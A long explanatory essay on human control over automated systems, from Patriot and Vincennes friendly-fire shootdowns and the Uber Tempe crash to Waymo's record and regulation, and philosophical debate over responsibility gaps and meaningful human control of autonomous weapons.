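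The director had no chance to veto the launch because he did not realise that his order would cause one. He could only have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, because the crews had followed their training. An official summary was more critical of the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details.

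If Hawley's account is right, the standby rule failed because it made the ordinary order "ready" equivalent to "fire", and the person giving the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The reprimand also looks like an example of Elish's "moral crumple zone", since the director took the blame for a danger that other people had created.

### Why a rare mistake can still be a common one

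Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against enemy ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate was much lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,500.

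Both figures are correct, but one flight in 20,500 is the risk to a pilot, while a crew looking at a threat on the screen needs to know how often such threats are real. In 2003 almost one in five was not, though this is a rough estimate because there were only 11 engagements. A crew that has heard how seldom the system misidentifies friendly aircraft could easily trust its alarms too much.

A crew that vetoed everything would have spared both aircraft and let all nine missiles through. A veto is useful only if the crew can tell the two false alarms from the nine real missiles.

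### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong instruction, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 40 people monitored gauges and did a tracking task with a computer's help. Thirty-nine of them followed wrong instructions from the computer, although they could have checked other information that contradicted the computer.

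Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air-defence branch, suspected something similar in the Patriot crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* quotes his concern about their "unwarranted trust in automation". But the comparison with the experiment is only partly right, because Skitka's participants ignored evidence in front of them, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence against the computer's classification. Even people free of automation bias might have fired.

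Vincennes is an even weaker example of automation bias, because the crew's reports contradicted the computer. The adviser failed to check, but he was trusting people he had worked with. Any group under pressure could make that mistake, even without a computer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

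If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make them worse at overruling it than no course at all. It may not hold, because the participants were members of the public who lacked a Patriot operator's training and weren't facing an apparent missile attack.

Making people answer for their performance may help. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, also described by Cummings, people in a flight simulator made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to justify their strategies and results. Having to do so gave them a reason to check the computer even when they ended up following it. Written justifications had the opposite effect in the Polish job centres, because staff there had to justify only their disagreements with the computer.

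### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air-defence systems have made very limited human control seem normal. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As computers took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, a role Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators have little to do most of the time, but in an emergency they must understand at once what the computer is doing and whether it is wrong.

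In their view, armed forces have in this way set an unspoken norm for how little control is enough. Diplomats at the United Nations have debated rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, but have mostly talked about future technology. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, suggested in 2020 that existing air defences seem to allow meaningful human control. It reasoned that these systems work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. But crews have also fired them at an airliner and a Tornado fighter jet.

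Hawley saw much the same problem from inside the Army. For about 20 years, US policy had required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. In practice, he writes, officials could say they had met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The response to the 2003 accidents is some evidence against the claim. The Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, the Army added more checks before a launch, and the Defense Science Board called for more control by operators. All three evidently thought the existing control was inadequate.

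Bode and Watts acknowledge tactical changes, but say that nobody has fundamentally reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. Their catalogue is good evidence that automation has spread, but weaker evidence that limited control has become a norm, because an army may regard it as a necessary evil rather than as appropriate.

### Speed, training and better displays

Defenders of these systems can reply that people must accept limited control if they want to stop fast weapons. Wiener feared that machines would act too quickly for people to correct them, but in air defence people want that speed. In 2003 none of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. Luckily, no more missiles came after the Air Force took over the authority to fire. Hawley writes that this change in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic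 missile lands.

This argument for automatic mode is strong for a heavy missile attack but weaker for the war Patriot crews were in, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation was a poor match for those conditions.

Better training might help operators use the time they have. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The Army has since used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley, it has not made training much longer. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and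 Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens.

Changing a display helps most when the machine has the right information but people are not getting it, as on Vincennes. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays. A clearer screen would not have helped with the Tornado, because the system had given it the wrong symbol. The people who could have prevented that mistake were those who wrote the classification rules, long before the crew's shift.

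Those rules and screens are hard to change later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so the US military should certify systems before awarding contracts. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces confusing displays to development processes in which operators give their opinion only during the final tests, when the basic design can no longer change.

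Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely. One accident cannot show whether the changes since 1988 have worked, but they have clearly not removed the danger.

### What a veto is worth

A veto is of little use when operators can judge the computer's decision only by information from the same computer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the missile symbol and the unanswered IFF signal. But the computer had already used the missing reply in classifying the track, so the reply's absence was not independent evidence that the symbol was right. Another minute with the same screen would have given the crew no better reason to doubt the symbol, unless the symbol itself had changed.

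People can still bring some knowledge of their own. Coalition aircraft were making nearly 1,400 flights a day, and a Patriot crew that kept this in mind, and knew which weapons Iraq was likely to use, would have had grounds to doubt any single alarm. They could not have worked out from this which alarm was false, but they would have had a reason to wait if they could risk it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, the delay might have killed the Patriot crew.

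Operators most need a second source of information, such as another radar or a report from someone who can see the aircraft. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Vincennes had a better source, the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Cox reports that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and giving off none of an F-14's radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did.

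## Driverless cars, from a watching driver to no driver

Unlike the Patriot crews, the operator of a self-driving test car can see the road for herself through the windscreen. She can also brake, and often has several seconds to do so. Human supervision should therefore work better in a car than at a radar screen, but it failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, when a test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down.

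### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and the operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk when the car hit her at 39 mph. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

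The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds, so it detected her early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
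| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after continuously classifying that person as a pedestrian.

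Uber knew that people cross roads in this way, although it had largely left the situation out of its software. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for very hard or very abrupt braking. The software then delayed braking for one second, a measure Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

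The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

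The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

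The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

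Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". She had the power to stop the car and would have had time to do so, and she broke a phone ban that Uber could enforce by firing drivers. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, 35 years before the crash, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the parts they could not automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

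Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become more like the inexperienced operator by the time they have to take over. They must also work out what has gone wrong, probably in a situation that was too difficult for the machine.

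It is also hard to keep watching through long stretches in which nothing happens, as Hawley observed of Patriot crews. An operator whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes has good reason to watch the road and gets plenty of practice at intervening. If the car makes one mistake a year, she may have to watch for 2,000 working hours to catch it. Improving the car therefore makes its operator less fit to take over, unless the designers do something to prevent this.

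The Tempe crash is good evidence for this argument's point about attention. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching off, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but the one for the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late if she had again needed three seconds.

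The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, so the crash is not evidence that her driving skills had deteriorated. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency (monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails), although watching a television show does not look like an ordinary lapse of attention. Dismissing one careless operator would not have solved this problem, because Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

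About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars with the same staff. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. The second operator and the camera help to keep someone attentive, and the braking changes make safety less dependent on that attention.

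### Moor's argument against overriding

If people are poor supervisors of good machines, a company might do better to remove the supervisor. Moor's 1979 article contains an argument for this, where it discusses the rule that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor called the rule a "dubious maxim", but found it more reasonable than two others he rejected. One would reserve for people any decision they want to make, and the other any decision they can make more competently than computers.

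Moor argued that people should judge computer decisions by whether they promote human goals and values. He described safe computer-driven cars whose accidents soar when people use the override, which makes a strong case for removing it. Even if the example is unrealistic, it counts against the rule that people should never give up the override, because an absolute rule fails if there could be even one justified exception.

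Applying the argument to real cars requires more care, because people tend to grab the wheel when something already looks dangerous. Trips with an override could therefore have more crashes even if overriding helps. Suppose that drivers take over 1,000 times and crash in 50 of those cases. That crash rate is far higher than on ordinary trips, but if the computer would have crashed 80 times in the same situations, the drivers prevented 30 crashes. Moor's conclusion follows only if the computer would have done better in the cases in which people overrode it. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have done better than the computer and saved Herzberg.

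Lawmakers have tended to favour the override. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) discusses two international treaties under which drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Governments amended one of them to clarify that drivers still have control if they can override or switch off systems that influence the driving. Smith finds this striking because it protects drivers' authority to disable equipment that may make them safer. The amendment does not require an override for systems that comply with international vehicle regulations, so it allows Moor's exception.

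Smith also notes that most cars have no speed limiter or alcohol lock, although either could save many lives. People who defend the override as a safety measure would have to explain why they leave so much to the driver when the evidence suggests that leaving less would be safer.

### Kuflik's duty of review

Kuflik would let people defer to a better decision-maker as long as they keep reviewing whether it deserves that deference, a duty he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. This duty is compatible with Moor's car, because a regulator can still take the model off the road later even if a passenger cannot take the wheel during a trip.

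Like Kuflik, Moor wanted people to keep questioning a computer's competence, and he warned that economic incentives could discourage them. The two therefore disagree only slightly. Moor denies that people must be able to reverse every decision, while Kuflik insists that they must be able to end the arrangement.

In a warning similar to Bainbridge's, Kuflik says that people magnify their own fallibility if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the human experience on which the programs were based. If a regulator's staff no longer know how a careful driver passes a road crew, they will find it hard to judge whether a machine does it well.

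### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs robotaxis that are close to Moor's example. They carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A passenger can ask the car to pull over but cannot steer it.

Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been. The method is to take the rate at which human drivers crash in the same areas, work out how many crashes that rate would produce over Waymo's mileage, and compare the result with the number Waymo actually had. The company publishes the differences, from which the approximate totals follow:

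| Type of crash | Fewer crashes | Reduction | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 357 | 82% | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | About 58 | About 3 |

The count includes every crash that involved a Waymo car, regardless of fault, so the company cannot improve its record by blaming other drivers. However, Waymo produced the figures itself and chose the method of comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind an earlier set of figures had passed peer review, and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data.

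An independent study found a smaller difference in the same direction. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, although they had more in Austin. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash in different periods, so they do not conflict.

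The record is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries on city streets. The evidence is weaker for freeways, because an earlier version of Waymo's data page described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets. The cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even average human driving would lead to only about three deaths over this distance.

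The figures also don't test the second half of Moor's example, in which overriding makes things worse, because nobody in these cars overrides the software. The record supports letting the software drive, but it isn't evidence against giving passengers a brake pedal.

### Where control went when the driver left

Some of the driver's control went to remote staff. According to Waymo, a car in a confusing situation, such as a lane blocked by cones, can send a question and camera images to a person elsewhere. That person can answer the question or suggest a path, but the software continues to drive and may reject the suggestion. Staff deal only with cars that send questions, so they avoid the boredom of constant watching. But if the software wrongly treats a closed lane as open, it may not send a question, and staff would not know to help.

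Regulators control where the cars may go. CBS News reports that Waymo's permit in Southern California mainly covered the city of Los Angeles before it was expanded in November 2025. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), looks at passenger safety. A letter from CPUC (2026) addresses Waymo's request to approve an updated safety plan for its larger operating area. These limits are set in advance, like those that armies set on some weapons, but here an outside authority has to agree to them.

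California strengthened its powers over driverless cars in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains that a company must test first with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars and other light vehicles. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

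A regulator can also end a company's driverless service. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, lost its permit for commercial service and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper by the California State Assembly.

Recalls let people change the software. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes a recall that followed 13 reported incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo kept the affected cars off highways until it could update them.

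### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The update did not solve the problem. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, after saying it had improved the software. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), another Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

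On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

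The restriction is close to what Kuflik asks for. The DMV withdrew the software's authority where it had performed badly and left it in place on city streets, where Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. But despite the earlier review, the cars had returned to the freeways with a fault that reappeared within four months. People discovered the fault had returned because cars again drove into areas where crews were working, and it was partly luck that nobody was hurt.

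Crash statistics could not have revealed this danger, because they don't count a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. An average can also hide who bears a risk. A driverless car may be safer than a taxi for its passengers but more dangerous for road workers, who did not choose to ride in it.

Moor would presumably ask whether the restriction makes people safer overall. Some passengers will now travel on the same freeways with human drivers, who may crash more often. If so, the DMV could be preventing a few frightening incidents but causing more injuries. Waymo's comparison cannot answer this question if its benchmarks cover only surface streets, and the DMV had to decide without knowing. It still had good reason to act, because one attempt to fix a known fault had failed.

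Waymo will meanwhile keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A person will therefore be back in the car, watching, on the roads where the regulator has lost confidence in the software. These specialists will have the problem Bainbridge described, because their cars will usually drive well and give them little to do.

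### Whether control over a fleet is control over a decision

Nobody at Waymo or the DMV chose to send a car into the closure at Burlingame, and nobody stopped one from entering. Waymo and the DMV control the range of decisions the software may make and where it may make them. Smith distinguishes control that commandeers from control that only checks. A driver can commandeer a car by taking the wheel, whereas a regulator checks the fleet without knowing which car will next need checking.

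For some purposes this is better than having a driver. A person who learns to slow down near road works changes only their own driving, while a software update can change thousands of cars. Uber's simulation suggests that with software from September 2018, the car would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact.

Cars running the same software also repeat each other's mistakes. Three cars with the same fault can easily misread the same road closure in the same way, which three human drivers would be unlikely to do unless they were following each other. Control over a fleet therefore has to work faster as the fleet grows, because each week of delay exposes more people to any undiscovered fault.

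Control over a fleet can thus determine how often a certain kind of bad decision occurs, but not what each decision will be. That may be enough for braking and steering, where people mostly care about how many crashes there are. It is less satisfactory when someone is entitled to a justification for a particular decision, as the student refused a loan would be. Even if the bank's program makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, that does not justify refusing her.

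It also works mainly by learning from earlier failures. Uber improved its software only after Herzberg's death, and the order to stay off freeways was a response to earlier incidents. The two-minute rule for emergency areas comes closest to controlling what a particular car is about to do, but an official first has to know there is a reason to use it.

Removing the driver makes it harder to put all the blame on the person with the least influence over the design. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat. California's new rules allow the police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

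## Weapons that choose their own targets within limits set beforehand

California's regulators decide where Waymo's cars may drive, and the software makes the decisions on the road. Armies can organise an attack in a similar way. A commander sets the place, the time and the type of target, then releases a weapon that searches for a target to destroy. Unlike a car, the weapon may kill people when it works as intended.

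Loitering munitions, which can work this way, are drones with warheads that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends one to a valley five kilometres long and four wide, whose villagers have left. It may attack only between 2:00 and 2:40 in the morning, and only mobile rocket launchers, which its software recognises as heavy trucks with something long raised at an angle. If it finds none, it lands and disarms itself. The enemy jams radio signals, so nobody can monitor the munition or call it back.

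The commander cannot intervene once the munition has been launched, so any control she has comes from what she decided beforehand. If the munition kills the wrong people, someone should presumably answer for their deaths, but some philosophers have argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible.

### Why there may be nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that go on learning while people use them:

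1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among different actions.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. Operators who use it as specified take over control of it, and responsibility comes with that control. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
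3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be fairly responsible.

The result is a responsibility gap. Matthias expected it to widen because people will not give up learning machines, which they need for tasks that simpler machines cannot do.

Even for simple objects, responsibility for harm depends on the specification. If a candle burns down a house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode. Nobody can divide responsibility this way in advance for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child, though neither the parents nor the manufacturer chose to make it gallop.

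Even if a manufacturer can prove that its machines do well on average, it cannot use that proof to predict every failure. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody could have predicted this from proof that average waiting times would fall. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors, so the manufacturer cannot promise to remove them all.

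The argument depends on the claim that people who cannot predict a machine's particular acts have too little control to be responsible for them. Matthias weakens this claim in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons and draws a stronger conclusion. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft identifies the soldiers correctly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

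Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who that might be:

| Candidate | Why Sparrow rules them out |
|---|---|
| The programmers | They may have warned the army about the risk, and a more autonomous machine can make more choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged |
| The commanding officer | Orders influence the machine but do not determine which targets it chooses |
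| The machine | Whoever is responsible must be open to punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer |

Sparrow argues that using such a weapon is unethical if no one can be held responsible for what it does. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be held responsible for their actions.

Sparrow's argument applies only to future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, with orders merely influencing them. He accepts that a commander who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because she took that risk when she gave the order. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery that commanders were responsible for them in the same way.

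The munition over the valley has no values and is much more like a shell, but its mistakes are harder to tabulate. Gunners know roughly how far their shells stray, and a shell that misses usually lands near its target, whereas the munition's mistakes depend on what happens to be in the valley.

### Answering for the risk

The main reply to both arguments is that people can be responsible for releasing a machine even if they cannot predict what it will do. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if they use it and cause unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This is consistent with Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control, because all these people controlled their own decisions and could have known about the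 danger.

People already reason this way about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame officers for acts they could not control. The comparison with drunk driving answers part of this objection, because the law can punish a driver for taking a deadly risk without treating him as if he meant to hit the pedestrian. Likewise, the commander would answer for releasing the munition, not for choosing its victims. But then nobody would answer for the deaths as deliberate killings. In Sparrow's example, the soldiers' families would learn that someone had been reckless, although the same act by a pilot would have been a war crime. Sparrow thinks families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted, and a commander who took a chance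 could give them only a poor reason.

The reply is also less convincing when the risk was reasonable to take. Suppose tests show that the munition attacks the wrong target once in 500 releases, and every other way of destroying the launchers would kill more civilians. A commander who checks the valley carefully and then releases one has done nothing wrong. If the army releases 1,000 of them, it should expect about two attacks on the wrong target, and possibly no commander will deserve blame for either.

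Societies already accept some harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Sparrow also accepts that no one is to blame for some deaths in war, but he would rule out a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

Whoever approved the munition still has to defend accepting one wrongful attack in 500. The reply therefore moves much of the responsibility from the commander to the people who test and approve weapons, just as removing the driver moved control of Waymo's cars to the company and its regulators. The reply works less well for a weapon that keeps learning, because the weapon in the air next month will differ from the one the army tested, and the figure of one in 500 may no longer apply.

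### From a campaign phrase to a theory

According to the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), the phrase "meaningful human control" was coined in 2013 by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after a rule in the law of war that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The phrase became popular with campaigners and governments, and researchers later applied it to medicine and driverless cars.

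Article 36 said little about what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that without a theory of such control, lawmakers did not know what to require and engineers did not know what to build. The paper took its own theory from work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

Fischer and Ravizza ask what kind of control makes people responsible for everyday actions. They are compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. This view suits a theory about machines because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape such causes, any decision handed to a machine might automatically fall outside human responsibility.

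They call this kind of control "guidance control", and it has two requirements. The first is that the process leading to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a wide enough range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so the process that keeps them at home is not responsive enough.

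The other requirement is that the process must be the person's own. People make it their own when they recognize from the evidence that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those effects. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but does so through a process that belongs to someone else.

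Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this by counting the machine as part of the process through which people act, so that the munition, its software, the commander and her staff form one decision-making system. They set two conditions that the system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The **tracking** condition requires that the system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the result. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, so that the person would not hold it if it were false.

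A program built to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can give right answers without tracking. It did well on its pictures only because it was detecting snow, and most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The **tracing** condition is that what the system does must lead back to proper moral understanding in at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must:

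- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have;
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

One person has to both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody has bad intentions and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere.

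Both conditions are necessary for control, but meeting them does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war. The weapon meets both conditions because it does what she wants and she understands it, so she has meaningful control over it and is guilty of the attack.

### The munition and the fire engine

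The commander in the invented case wants to destroy launchers and has moral reasons to spare civilians and anyone who surrenders. The munition's software responds to none of these reasons directly. Miller argues that programmers can give machines only non-moral stand-ins for moral principles, such as a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear a certain shade of blue and are not close to other figures. The munition's stand-in is a rule to strike heavy trucks with something long raised at an angle.

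A description that stands in for the reason to attack is good enough as long as it picks out the same targets as that reason. Limits on where and when the weapon operates help ensure that it does. In an empty valley at two in the morning, nearly all trucks that fit the description of a launcher will be launchers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists away from it.

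Three possible attacks show how the conditions work:

| What the munition attacks | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher in a farmyard where nobody expected one | Met | Met, if the commander understood the weapon and her own role |
| A launcher whose crew are standing beside it with their hands up | Not met | Met, if she knew that it could not recognise surrender |
| A fire engine with its ladder raised | Not met | Depends on whether anyone was in a position to foresee it |

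The commander did not predict the details of the attack in the farmyard, but she wanted to destroy launchers wherever they were in the valley. She therefore keeps control without knowing where the munition will find one.

The weapon is known to handle surrender poorly, and the limits reduce this risk less than they reduce the risk to civilians. The army can choose a valley without villagers, but any valley with launchers will also have soldiers who might surrender. The commander can only decide whether that risk is acceptable, and she would be responsible for the decision.

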